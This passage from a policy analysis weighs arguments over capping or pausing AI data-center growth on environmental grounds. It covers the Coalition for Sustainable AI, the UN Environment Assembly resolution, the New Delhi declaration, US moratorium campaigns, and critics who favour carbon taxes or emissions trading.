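Campaigners think of a limit as a rule that governments impose, while the coalition's members think of it as an obstacle, such as a shortage of power or water, that would stop companies from deploying AI widely. The members introduce their commitments as ways to ensure that AI helps the environment "and can be deployed at scale". They support common metrics, life-cycle analysis, reporting frameworks, research on leaner algorithms, and infrastructure in line with global environmental commitments. The infrastructure commitment comes closest to a restraint, but it has no numerical target, deadline or penalty.

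A simple identity shows how the same premise can lead either way:

total footprint = amount of AI use × footprint per unit of use

If AI use grows tenfold, the footprint per unit of use has to fall by 90% to keep the total footprint from growing. Supporters of growth expect engineers and clean power to achieve that. Supporters of a cap don't want to rely on it, so they would limit the total and let companies work out how much AI fits under the limit.

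Supporters of growth also count the emissions AI prevents elsewhere. If using AI to manage power grids avoids more carbon than data centers emit, total emissions could fall even as AI's own footprint grows. In that case, a ceiling on AI alone would limit AI's emissions when the total is what matters.

The two camps therefore disagree mostly about whether efficiency and clean power will keep up with demand, and about who should bear the risk if they don't. If they do keep up, a ceiling set at the boundary would rarely restrict anyone. If they fall behind, the coalition has no fallback, since the Shared Vision names no point at which its members would build less. Someone who believes in planetary boundaries and expects efficiency gains to be enough could still reasonably accept a ceiling as insurance.

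Nobody has established what share of any environmental boundary belongs to AI, so a government might set a ceiling too low and block uses that were worth their footprint. That is a decent reason to refuse a ceiling, but it is mainly a reason to set one carefully. A simpler explanation for the ceiling's absence is that many of the signatories would not have signed a text that contained one.

### What diplomats cut in Nairobi

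In October 2025, Kenya, one of the coalition's founding supporters, presented a draft resolution on sustainable AI for the UN Environment Assembly, where the world's governments negotiate environmental resolutions (Naliaka, 2025, *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*). The Assembly adopted a resolution, UNEP/EA.7/Res.9, on 12 December, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI welcomed it in *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*.

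By then the delegates had removed much of the specific language. A draft had asked UNEP to explore the impacts of AI systems "across their lifecycle", from mining to scrap. Annotated drafts show that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete those words, while Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the EU wanted to keep them. The final text omits them, along with earlier references to AI's water and energy consumption.

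The *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily reporting service that covered the talks, describes a dispute over draft text encouraging water efficiency in AI infrastructure. Many delegates found the text too prescriptive and wanted wording that would not go out of date. Their objection had some merit, because cooling with less water can take more electricity. Others replied that AI's effects on water and energy were already well documented. A small group also tried to agree on a paragraph promoting standards, norms or policies for "end-to-end" sustainability, but the Bulletin's summary of the adopted resolution contains no such provision.

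The resolution nearly failed because of a dispute over finance. Saudi Arabia and Iran insisted that finance should flow mainly from developed to developing countries, while Britain and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise encourages partnerships and investment but does not require rich countries to pay for AI capacity in poor ones.

The Assembly asked UNEP to produce a report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, and to help governments exchange experience voluntarily. Both tasks depend on UNEP finding the money. Governments agreed to encourage one another to improve environmental data and to minimize AI's impacts.

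The EU co-sponsored the resolution anyway. The Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025) describes the adopted version as less ambitious than Kenya's proposal but valuable for the clear mandate it gave UNEP. The Council's *Assessment of UNEA-7* reaches the same conclusion.

The mandate is broad enough for UNEP to study the whole life cycle even without those words. But governments that dislike the result can now point out that they declined to ask for a life-cycle study. The omission matters most for materials, because a report on only the operation of data centers would miss most of the metal and mineral depletion that Mistral AI found.

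Supporters of cleaner growth often treat measurement as the step that everyone can accept. In Nairobi governments could not agree on what to measure.

### New Delhi's voluntary principles

The United States rejected the Nairobi session's outcomes but ten weeks later endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. The countries include Britain, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates.

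These governments recognized AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stressed the importance of energy-efficient systems. They also recognized the Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the principles support metrics for energy and water efficiency, although delegates had cut water from the UN text shortly before. The three governments that had objected in Nairobi may have been more opposed to a UN mandate than to the subject.

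India and France chaired the working group behind the principles. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* describes the aim as making sure people see efficiency as a foundation for innovation and access rather than a limitation. In the procurement passage that the coalition reproduces, countries are only "encouraged to consider" suitable policies, including using public purchasing to favor efficient hardware and models.

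Thirteen frontier developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed separate commitments at the summit. They promised to publish insights into how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. The companies missing from the coalition's launch were thus willing to make voluntary promises, but neither promise concerns energy or water.

The summit also drew more than $200 billion in investment announcements. Singh and colleagues expect India's data-center capacity to rise from about 1.5 GW in 2025 to 9 GW by 2030. More efficient chips would let those sites do more computing but wouldn't reduce the power a site draws at full capacity. Developers in India can build a data center without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and national efficiency guidelines are advisory. Singh and colleagues want the government to attach sustainability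 conditions now, because adding them after construction will be harder.

### Does measuring first delay a limit?

Critics argue that voluntary bodies let companies look responsible while they keep building. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims concerned older, narrower kinds of AI, which have little to do with the current boom. Joshi called the promises "a blank cheque to pollute". This criticism weakens the argument that AI's savings elsewhere will offset its footprint, but it has little effect on the argument for more efficient data centers.

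The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) argues that AI summits give civil society a narrow opening, on terms that favor the industry. Public-interest AI was a formal theme in Paris, but the lasting news coverage was of President Macron boasting about French companies.

Governments and companies that oppose a ceiling reply that nobody can enforce a limit on something that nobody has defined. Kaveh Madani, who led a UN University study of AI's footprint, said, "We cannot properly manage what we do not measure" (United Nations University, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched that initiative in June 2026, asking AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centers on renewable power by 2030. Madani hoped that disclosure would correct false impressions of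 AI. Disclosure could also help those who want a ceiling, since opponents already cite the same impacts as reasons to curb data centers (Fortune, 2026).

The reply has some historical support. The UN climate treaty of 1992 obliged countries to publish inventories of their emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries five years later. But AI companies, unlike those countries, can still choose what to publish. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released a method for estimating the energy use of closed models from outside the companies, which is roughly what Strubell and colleagues had to do in 2019.

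The reply also works better for some limits than for others. A city can stop issuing permits without knowing any model's footprint. A cap on data-center electricity needs a legal definition of a data center and a meter, which the utility already has. A cap on training compute needs a count of calculations. A government does need common environmental metrics to cap emissions, water or materials over the whole life cycle, or to exempt cleaner models. Better data would also help it set the simpler limits at the right level, but it could introduce those limits before the data are available.

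Waiting also has a drawback, because at the growth rate Epoch AI found, the largest training runs will draw about nine times as much power by the next Environment Assembly in December 2027 as they did when the coalition launched.

Voluntary efforts continue to multiply. In September 2026, *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) announced an AI Energy Management Alliance with 18 members, including Google and Nvidia. In November, the ITU and the presidency of COP31, the annual UN climate conference, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* with backing from governments, companies and civil society groups, according to *COP31 rallies for sustainable AI development* (Gibson, 2026). Signatories acknowledge AI's demand for electricity, water, land and critical materials, and the need to manage that demand across AI's life cycle. The pledge restores much of what the Nairobi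 delegates cut, but its signatories say it will "create no new obligations".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments, which covered much more than the environment, were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to develop binding law (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The EU is attempting something similar for data centers, with energy ratings first and minimum standards later. Such a timetable would answer much of the criticism about delay, because companies would know when reporting ends and enforcement begins. The Shared Vision, the Nairobi resolution and the New Delhi declaration contain no such date.

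## Environmental groups that call for caps and moratoria

*Within Bounds*, which campaigners wrote for the Paris summit, started from the same planetary boundaries as the Coalition for Sustainable AI but called on governments to restrict data centers that could not grow sustainably. By the end of 2025, American groups were asking Congress to halt all new data centers.

### Growth only on strict conditions

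Five organizations, including the Green Screen Coalition and the energy campaign network Beyond Fossil Fuels, published the statement in February 2025. According to Low's *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (2026), it eventually drew over 130 signatories. One signatory, Climate Change AI, also produced the research inventory for the Coalition for Sustainable AI, so the two camps overlap a little.

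The signatories make their demand for moratoria or caps on data centers' energy use conditional, writing that "if AI infrastructure cannot grow sustainably, it must be limited." They don't specify a ceiling in terawatt-hours or choose between a temporary halt and a standing cap.

These groups would allow growth that met their other demands, which are strict. Data centers would have to run without fossil fuels, including diesel for backup generators. Their electricity would have to be renewable, local and "additional", meaning that it adds to existing and planned renewable power. New sites could not deplete water or land that people need. Technology companies would also have to end contracts that help oil and gas firms explore and drill.

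The rule on additional power is meant to stop companies from buying clean electricity that was already planned for other uses. Suppose a country plans a wind farm to replace a gas plant, and a data center then buys all the wind farm's output. The company can report clean electricity, but the gas plant keeps running and national emissions don't fall. Under the signatories' rule, the company would have to add a second wind farm to the grid. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *System Overload* (2025) defines an additional project as one that nobody would have built without the company's support, that receives no public money, and that doesn't crowd out other renewable projects. A regulator can easily check whether a project receives public money, but can only estimate what would have happened without the company.

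The signatories reject offsets for a similar reason. Amazon and Meta favor "emissionality", in which a company gets credit for the emissions its renewable projects avoid, wherever those projects are. A solar farm on a coal-heavy grid does avoid more carbon than the same farm on a clean one, but the signatories object that a company could claim to use renewable energy while its own data centers still ran on gas. Beyond Fossil Fuels wants companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with renewable power from the same grid, covering at least 90% of a new site's demand from the start and all of it by 2030.

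They also dismiss nuclear power as "largely a dangerous distraction". They argue that small modular reactors would arrive too late and that restarting closed plants, as Microsoft plans to do at Three Mile Island, carries safety risks. Beyond Fossil Fuels adds that nuclear power costs too much and that small reactors will not be available until after 2030. The delay is a good reason not to count on new reactors for this decade's data centers, but it is a weak argument for excluding them in the 2030s, when a standing cap would still be in force.

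### The American call for a halt

On 8 December 2025, more than 230 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building new data centers. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, organized the letter, and the signatories included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and many local groups that had formed to fight pipelines, fracking or nuclear plants. The text, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists five harms, of which three are environmental:

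- Tripling the number of data centers within five years would use as much electricity as about 30 million households.
- Cooling them would take as much water as 18.5 million households use.
- Fossil fuels supply 56% of data centers' electricity.

The groups also cite rising electricity prices and lost jobs. They claim that data centers were the main cause of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, which is doubtful because the evidence on prices is mixed. Their evidence for job losses is an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

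The halt would last "until adequate regulations can be enacted". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch gave NPR some examples of such rules (Brady, *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*). Congress could give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission more oversight of data centers, regulate their use of cooling water, or bring their construction under existing environmental laws. These are all conditions on how companies build, so if Congress adopted them, the halt could end and data centers could go on growing. But in their letter the groups also ask for rules that "fully protect" communities, the environment and public health, and an opponent of any site could argue that the rules never do.

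Food & Water Watch had earlier campaigned for a national ban on fracking. Its allies introduced bills in Congress several times, but none became law, and gas drilling is now booming.

The data-center campaign has grown, but its demands have changed little. On 11 June 2026, a week after New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium, more than 520 groups sent Congress a second letter. The passages from it quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) closely follow the first letter, including the condition for ending the halt. The groups named no bill, although Food & Water Watch supports one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

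The campaign is less clear about which data centers it wants to stop. Food & Water Watch's press release, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), describes a halt on new hyperscale sites, which are very large and usually draw tens to hundreds of megawatts or more. In the letter itself, the groups ask for a halt on "new data centers". The narrower halt would mostly affect the biggest cloud and AI companies, while the broader one would also stop a hospital group or a regional bank from building a small data center.

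On the day of the second letter, Food & Water Watch and seven other organizations launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share resources among local campaigns and press for halts at every level of government. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), one member had helped communities in Indiana stop at least a dozen projects, and another had worked with partners to pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina.

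The coalition's members want different things from a halt. GreenLatinos says it will oppose every new project until strong federal rules exist. Third Act, a group for older activists, wants time to "get it right". Emily Wurth, the organizing director of Food & Water Watch, wants the public to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate sustainably, and her pause would become a ban if it can't.

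Federal rules seem unlikely soon. The day before the June letter, Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said he would not set national requirements for data centers. Unless Congress wrote the rules itself, a halt that lasted until federal rules were in place could easily outlast the current administration.

In November the campaign turned to federal land, which Food & Water Watch accuses technology companies of seeking in order to get around local opposition. More than 160 groups told Congress to keep AI data centers off public lands and to reject a bill to speed up permits, according to Gladstone's *160+ Groups to Congress* (2026). Two weeks later, a coalition called for an immediate moratorium on data centers there, citing unresolved legal, environmental and tribal concerns, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*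 (2026).

### AI Now's time-bound moratorium

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that signed *Within Bounds*, argues that a moratorium should be national. When a data center connects to the grid in one town, every customer in the utility's region may pay more. Developers can also move to a neighboring district with weaker protections, so a town that acts alone can lose the tax revenue and still be exposed to the pollution. AI Now's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water.

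AI Now wants a "time-bound" federal halt so that states, local governments and utility commissions can write their own rules. Any accompanying federal standards would let them set stricter ones. The institute doesn't say how long the halt should last, though it points to a proposal by Indigenous groups for a three-year halt on tribal lands. That proposal's full title also includes the condition "Until Public Protections Are in Place". If some states never act, a halt with an end date would still expire, but one that depends on a condition could let a single reluctant state hold up construction everywhere.

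The AI Now Institute presents the moratorium as part of a wider toolkit that puts the strongest policies first and includes weaker protections for places where those policies aren't feasible.

### Why climate organizations took up data centers

Most of the older environmental groups came to the issue late. Low, who interviewed nine people from such organizations and analyzed eight reports, found that the first to act were campaign networks, small groups working on both digital rights and the environment, and technology-minded staff in branches of the big federations. One interviewee said that because groups campaign mainly on social media, they find it very hard to publish any position more nuanced than a demand to stop something now. That is one person's view, but it may help explain why calls for a halt attract hundreds of signatures.

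Climate activists in the United States could also win fights against data centers, because county boards could still refuse permits even though federal climate policy had stalled. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on 31 December 2025, after the Trump administration had cut clean-energy spending and attacked environmental rules. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the network's campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to fighting data centers.

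In an interview for the AI Now Institute, the writer Naomi Klein argues that demand from data centers rescued the gas industry just as solar power was becoming cheaper than gas. She says society can build the infrastructure for large-scale AI or move off fossil fuels in time, but "We can't do both." She does not object to using AI for medical research or to run renewable energy more efficiently. She thinks these uses need small, carefully chosen datasets and no massive build-out.

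Klein also calls this the most unifying struggle she has seen, because it brings together workers and environmentalists, and people from both parties. A coalition that broad probably includes many people who care more about their bills than about the climate. Food & Water Watch cites surveys by the news outlet Heatmap in which 61% of people supported a national moratorium, but that figure doesn't show how many had environmental reasons.

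Campaigners often combine three arguments: that AI must fit within a fixed ecological budget, that scarce clean power should go to other uses first, and that construction should wait until its effects are known. Only the budget argument supports a permanent cap.

### A fixed ecological budget

In *From innovation to overshoot*, Tsougka and Warso (2025) make the budget argument for the European Union. They work for ECOS, an environmental standards group, and Open Future, a think tank, both of which signed *Within Bounds*. They argue that the rebound effect cancels the savings from more efficient chips, so only a limit on the total can keep computing within planetary boundaries.

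They therefore want legally binding targets to reduce data centers' energy use and greenhouse gas emissions, but they don't say how large the reductions should be. They cite a McKinsey projection that data centers in Europe will go from using about 62 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year to more than 150 by 2030, so any reduction in energy use would reverse the present trend.

This argument supports a permanent cap because new laws and research don't increase the amount of carbon the atmosphere can hold. But the budget is for emissions, water and materials, and electricity is only a proxy for them. As power got cleaner, a fixed ceiling on electricity would become stricter than necessary to limit emissions, so the government would have to keep raising it or cap emissions directly. A cap on materials would need less adjusting, because clean electricity does little to reduce the mining needed for each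 server.

One objection is that planetary boundaries don't determine AI's share of the total environmental impact. Tsougka and Warso reply with the principle of sufficiency, which means asking how much of a service people need before asking how to supply it efficiently. They would give priority to healthcare, education, science and public welfare. They count targeted advertising, feeds designed to maximize screen time, high-frequency trading, cosmetic filters and mass-produced synthetic content as non-essential.

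The Shift Project, a French think tank, has proposed sorting computing services into four tiers, from essential public services down to services that are nice to have. When electricity ran short, operators could switch off the lowest tier first. Before approving new sites, governments would also require operators to use existing ones fully and justify any expansion.

Sufficiency gives a government a way to decide AI's share, but a cap alone would not enforce that decision. Advertisers could still outbid schools for the remaining capacity, so someone would have to ration it by use. That is hard because the same general-purpose model may help a doctor read a paper and a marketing firm write product descriptions. The list of non-essential uses also includes several that don't need a frontier model, such as high-frequency trading and cosmetic filters. A government that restricted every use on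 the list might cut a lot of other computing before it slowed frontier scaling.

Tsougka and Warso also dispute the view that governments should collect better data first. They support common reporting standards but argue that operators already know enough to take responsibility and that waiting for perfect data leads to inaction. Their case is stronger for electricity, which utilities already meter, than for materials, which even Mistral AI could only approximate.

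### First claim on clean power

The priority argument holds that clean electricity is scarce and that some uses of it should come before others. It doesn't require calculating AI's share of the planet's resources. *Within Bounds* would put homes, schools and hospitals ahead of AI, along with electric heating and transport, since heat pumps and electric cars replace equipment that burns fuel.

*System Overload*, which uses figures from Beyond Fossil Fuels, projects the electricity demand of new data centers in the EU up to 2030 and considers two ways to meet it. If fossil fuels met much of the demand, the data centers would add 121 million tons of carbon dioxide over six years. Beyond Fossil Fuels compares this total with what the gas plants of Italy, Germany and the UK emitted in 2024, although the gas plant figure covers only one year.

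In the other scenario, the new sites run mostly on renewable power that Europe already plans to build. By 2030, they would use about 138 TWh of it a year, roughly a fifth of the renewable generation the EU expects to add. Electrifying transport is expected to take about 130 TWh over the same period. If all 138 TWh would otherwise have replaced gas power, the gas plants left running would emit about 68 million tons in 2030, assuming the carbon intensity Epoch AI used for Grok 4.

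The estimate of a fifth assumes that data centers would bring no renewable supply of their own. The researchers were exploring that scenario, not forecasting it, and their calculation shows why additional supply matters. They also concede that existing plans probably already allow for some of the new demand.

The priority argument supports a limit only while clean power is scarce, and it does not apply to a data center that brings enough new supply. The scarcity could ease, since renewables' share of EU electricity rose from 34% in 2019 to 47% in 2024. If supply exceeded demand from homes, cars and factories, data centers would not need to wait for power. A cap that rose with the supply of clean power would therefore fit this argument better than a permanent ceiling or a halt with a fixed end date. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025) took much the same position in a press statement for the Paris summit,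 saying that companies should keep data centers in line with renewable capacity or "not build them at all".

The scarcity of low-carbon electricity is also partly a choice. Campaigners who reject nuclear power rule out one source of it, which makes the case for rationing the rest look stronger. In Maryland, Food & Water Watch's *Say NO to Data Centers* opposes new nuclear plants as well as new gas plants for data centers. Someone who accepts nuclear power could agree with every step of the priority argument and still expect the limit to be looser or end sooner.

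Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, argues that data centers can help the energy transition as well as compete with it. A data center that cuts its demand when the grid is short of power can reduce the need for fossil-fuel backup and make the transition cheaper for everyone. Agora wants better incentives for operators to do this. A halt on new data centers would forgo the help they could give.

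*Within Bounds* calls for "grid-aware" computing, in which operators run heavy jobs when demand is low and renewable power is plentiful. This suits training better than inference, because pausing a training run for an hour doesn't keep a user waiting for an answer. But expensive chips lose money when idle, so companies have a strong reason to keep them running. Campaigners also point to the record on new renewable supply, with Beyond Fossil Fuels citing estimates that long-term contracts with renewable projects covered as little as 16% of the growth in Irish data centers' electricity demand between 2020 and 2023.

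The public seems sympathetic to these groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025) reports that 54% of respondents would give industries that need electricity to decarbonize priority over those that don't, "like data centres", and only 8% disagreed. The wording favors that answer, since few people would prioritize an industry described as not needing electricity to decarbonize. In the same poll, 72% backed policies requiring new renewables for new data centers, which would let companies keep building.

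### Waiting until the effects are known

The third argument is precaution. Matt Shorraw of the Pennsylvania branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a member of the new coalition, says data centers' combined effects on grids, water, air and nearby communities "remain poorly understood". He wants a halt to hyperscale sites until they have been thoroughly evaluated. The Maryland appeal also asks for a pause until lawmakers understand the full impacts.

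The argument is that a government can undo a delay more easily than an approval. A company can still build a delayed data center if it proves harmless, but a new gas plant built to power an approved one may run for decades. Our Revolution, another coalition member, similarly warns of projects that "lock us into decades of higher costs and greater climate risks".

Precaution supports only a pause, because the reason for it disappears once the effects are known. Construction would resume if the assessment found little harm. If it found severe harm, a government might impose a permanent cap, but because of the harm rather than uncertainty. Campaigners can't easily call for a pause because the harms are uncertain and a cap because they are known. The December letter describes the harms as "increasingly well-established", and if so, Congress could regulate them now without more research. The two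 arguments are compatible only if they concern different things, such as the known water use of one site and the unknown effect of fifty sites on the same river basin.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that a halt would jeopardize digital infrastructure that modern life depends on and damage American competitiveness. A government can't assume that the risks of waiting are small merely because nobody has built the data centers yet. Campaigners can fairly reply that a moratorium on new sites leaves existing ones running, which protects today's services. But it does nothing for new services that would need more capacity, so this reply would become weaker the longer the halt lasted.

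Another objection is that Congress could deal with the known harms through milder laws, which some consumer advocates prefer. Public Citizen calls for transparency, community protections and renewable power so that the build-out fits the clean-energy transition. But when a House committee took up a package of data-center bills in June 2026, more than 200 groups opposed it. Jones called one of the bills, the Ratepayer Protection Act, a "false solution" that would do nothing about electricity rates, water use or pollution, according to Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, described most of the package as a useful first step but not nearly enough, and backed a moratorium, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026).

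A halt also produces no knowledge by itself. The December letter doesn't ask Congress to fund measurements or set a deadline for a study, so a precautionary pause could end with little more known than when it began. The *Within Bounds* demands are more useful here because they would require operators to report the electricity use, water use and fuel mix of every existing site, and to publish a new site's expected impacts before building it.

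## Critics who say environmental harm does not justify a limit on AI

Many critics of a moratorium accept that data centers pollute but think limiting AI is an unfair or wasteful response. They would rather tax the pollution, cap it, or regulate the sites that cause it. Some also expect AI to do more good than harm, including for the climate.

### Why single out AI?

The writer Andy Masley has spent the past couple of years checking claims about AI's environmental harm. Jon Bateman, interviewing Masley for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that AI is an industry, so people should compare its electricity and water use with those of other industries. A data center's water use looks enormous compared with a household's, but not compared with a farm's.

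Some critics argue that AI's environmental harm is small compared with that of other industries, especially beef. Macdonald (2026), in *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, cites an estimate that cattle farming causes 41% of global deforestation. Willison repeats a TikTok creator's estimate that the beef and textile industries use at least 90 times as much water as AI data centers. Reason's *Data Centers Use Less Water Than Almond Farms—and Do More Good* (2026) makes a similar comparison with almond farming.

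Aviation emits close to a billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. AI emitted 33 to 80 million tons in 2025, according to an estimate that Joshi cites. If emissions on that scale justified halting AI's growth, they would have justified halting the construction of new airports decades ago.

Critics would find it harder to use video streaming as an example against campaigners for a moratorium on new data centers, because streaming also relies on data centers and the moratorium would restrict it too. Most of the electricity used to watch a film, however, goes to the viewer's television and home network. A cap on training compute would not affect streaming, so its supporters would need a stronger reason for treating AI differently.

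New York's restrictions on cryptocurrency mining give campaigners a precedent for limiting computing on environmental grounds. The IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* projects that crypto mining could produce 0.7% of the world's carbon dioxide by 2027, and its projection for data centers is of the same order of magnitude. In 2022 New York imposed a two-year halt on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power crypto mines, but miners could still expand on clean power.

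Campaigners can also accept the demand for consistency and ask for limits on other polluters. Besides its work on data centers, Food & Water Watch campaigns against factory farms and has tried to ban fracking. A government doesn't have to regulate every polluter at once, but it does need a reason to start with AI, and the reason usually given is AI's growth.

Data centers' electricity use has grown four times as fast as total electricity use since 2017, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Joshi cites. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) reports that the utility Entergy is building three gas plants in Louisiana to power a single Meta data center. Joshi notes that Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035 partly because of data centers, which American utilities now cite as a reason to keep coal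 plants open.

The IEA estimates that data centers will account for less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, according to Energy Connects' *How Europe's smart rules can turn data centres into green allies*, though that is several times their share of current use. McWilliams, an analyst quoted in the article, would treat data centers as a new heavy industry, like aluminum or ammonia, but one that already runs entirely on electricity and needs only a cleaner supply.

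AI is a special case in places such as Virginia or Louisiana, where data centers drive much of the growth in electricity demand. Even there, the worry is mainly about new fossil-fuel plants. A ban on those plants would address it whether the customer was a data center or a factory, so growth alone doesn't justify a limit on AI.

### A student's three tests for a moratorium

Macdonald was an undergraduate at Durham University when Washington and Lee University's student ethics journal published the paper in spring 2026. It proposes that a moratorium on data centers is justified only if their environmental costs meet at least one of three conditions:

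1. The harm is "rivalrous", meaning that it noticeably worsens climate change or shortages at other people's expense.
2. No milder policy could deal with it.
3. It will last and not fade as the technology improves.

Macdonald finds that data centers meet none of the three conditions for a moratorium. Requiring only one condition would be too lenient, because a trivial harm that lasted forever would then justify a moratorium. The paper's argument works better if all three are required, which is mostly how Macdonald treats them.

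Macdonald explains the first condition by imagining a student whose housemate takes one of their doughnuts. The loss matters much more if the box held three doughnuts than if it held twenty. Macdonald compares data centers and cryptocurrency to the housemate who takes one from a box of twenty, because together they account for about 2% of global energy demand, by the paper's figure.

Macdonald's test doesn't account for harm that adds up from many small sources, as climate change does. If fifty industries each produced 2% of the world's emissions, the test would excuse all of them.

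The paper also compares the 840,000 cubic meters of water it says data centers used worldwide in 2021 with the 10.55 billion cubic meters Ethiopia withdrew that year. The data-center figure is far too low. Masley, who is not an alarmist, gives an estimate, quoted by Willison, that works out to about 15 million cubic meters for AI data centers alone in 2023. That is still tiny compared with Ethiopia's withdrawals, but a global total can't show whether a particular data center is draining its local aquifer.

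On the second condition, Macdonald describes a town and a data center that draw on the same lake, which drives up the price of water. The town could divide the rights to the lake instead of closing the data center. This is a sensible answer where a government is willing to divide them. But campaigners often want a halt because no government has yet acted, and dividing the rights can't protect the lake until it is actually done.

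The third condition depends on efficiency. Macdonald cites a 30-fold fall in the energy used per AI prompt between 2023 and 2024, but also cites projections that total harm will rise into the late 2020s. Even if emissions fell after that, much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere for centuries. If the harm is temporary, that is also a stronger argument against a permanent cap than against a temporary moratorium.

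Macdonald adds that the case for a halt would have justified banning cars and coal, which polluted for much longer before anyone cleaned them up. That is a fair warning about how much people can lose from a ban. But coal smoke shortened people's lives for generations, and earlier governments weren't necessarily right to tolerate it.

### Charging for the damage

Economists usually prefer to tax a harm and let people decide whether the activity is still worth it. If a government charged $200 for each ton of carbon dioxide, a kilowatt-hour of gas power would cost a data center about 10 cents more, and one from the Texas grid that supplied Olmo 3 about 7 cents more. Solar power would cost nothing extra. The operator could switch to cleaner power, drop its least valuable computing, or pay the tax, while a moratorium would not allow that choice.

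Matthew Yglesias proposes a tax of this kind in the newsletter Slow Boring. To explain why he opposes a ban, he imagines a National Cancer Shield, a machine that would prevent all cancer in the United States but need 100 terawatt-hours of new electricity. He argues that Americans would build it, burning gas to run it if they had to, and that the country would be better off despite the higher emissions. He concludes that any valuable new use for electricity raises the amount of warming worth accepting, and he accuses climate groups of calling AI a bubble to avoid facing this.

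The thought experiment shows that a rise in emissions can be worth it, but not that this one is. The shield would benefit every American, while data centers also run advertising and scams. Yglesias argues that AI is valuable because investors expect to make money from it, but that measures what customers will pay and leaves out harm to everyone else. A carbon tax would correct for the emissions but would still favor the customers with the most money. Campaigners who want schools and hospitals to come first would not accept that way of choosing between uses.

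Yglesias also concedes Bender and colleagues' point that the people who gain from AI are mostly not the ones its emissions will harm. A carbon tax paid to the US Treasury would not compensate people in hot, poor countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh unless Congress sent the money abroad.

Macdonald worries that a company as rich as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could absorb a tax. But even a rich company saves money by buying clean power when that costs less than the tax. If the company pays the tax and carries on as before, total emissions may barely fall. An economist would accept that result because the company has paid for the damage, but someone who believes in a fixed ecological budget would not.

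The practical objection to carbon taxes is that voters dislike them. Yglesias hopes to get around this by taxing only data centers, which voters also dislike, and by penalizing American companies that use untaxed data centers abroad. His proposal is politically clever but inconsistent, because a steelworks could burn the same gas without paying the tax.

Other critics want companies to pay for the strain they put on the grid. Lyons (2026) argues in *The Water Fight Over Data Centers Is a Distraction* that worries about water are overblown and that the real fight is over the grid. Indiana has an "80/20" law that is supposed to make data centers pay most of the cost of serving them, but a consumer advocate told Fortune (2025) that the first filing under the law still left other customers with nearly 40% of the bill. Charges like these also do little for the climate unless they discourage gas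 plants.

Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. It argues that the best place for a data center depends on thousands of local facts about substations, fiber routes, water and land, which no regulator could gather but which market prices reflect. This is a good reason to doubt that officials can plan the build-out site by site. But prices leave out harms that companies don't have to pay for, such as the smoke from their turbines. Masley, who thinks most of the panic about data centers is misplaced, says xAI's polluting sites are the clearest examples of data centers he would have wanted to stop.

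### When emissions are already capped

A government can also cap emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Such a system changes the case for a limit on AI more than most campaigners acknowledge.

Suppose a region issues allowances for 100 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and its power plants and factories use all of them. Generating electricity for new data centers would then add 10 million tons. The government issues no extra allowances, so power companies bid up the price until other emitters find it cheaper to cut 10 million tons than to keep buying. Total emissions stay at 100 million tons, but allowances cost more.

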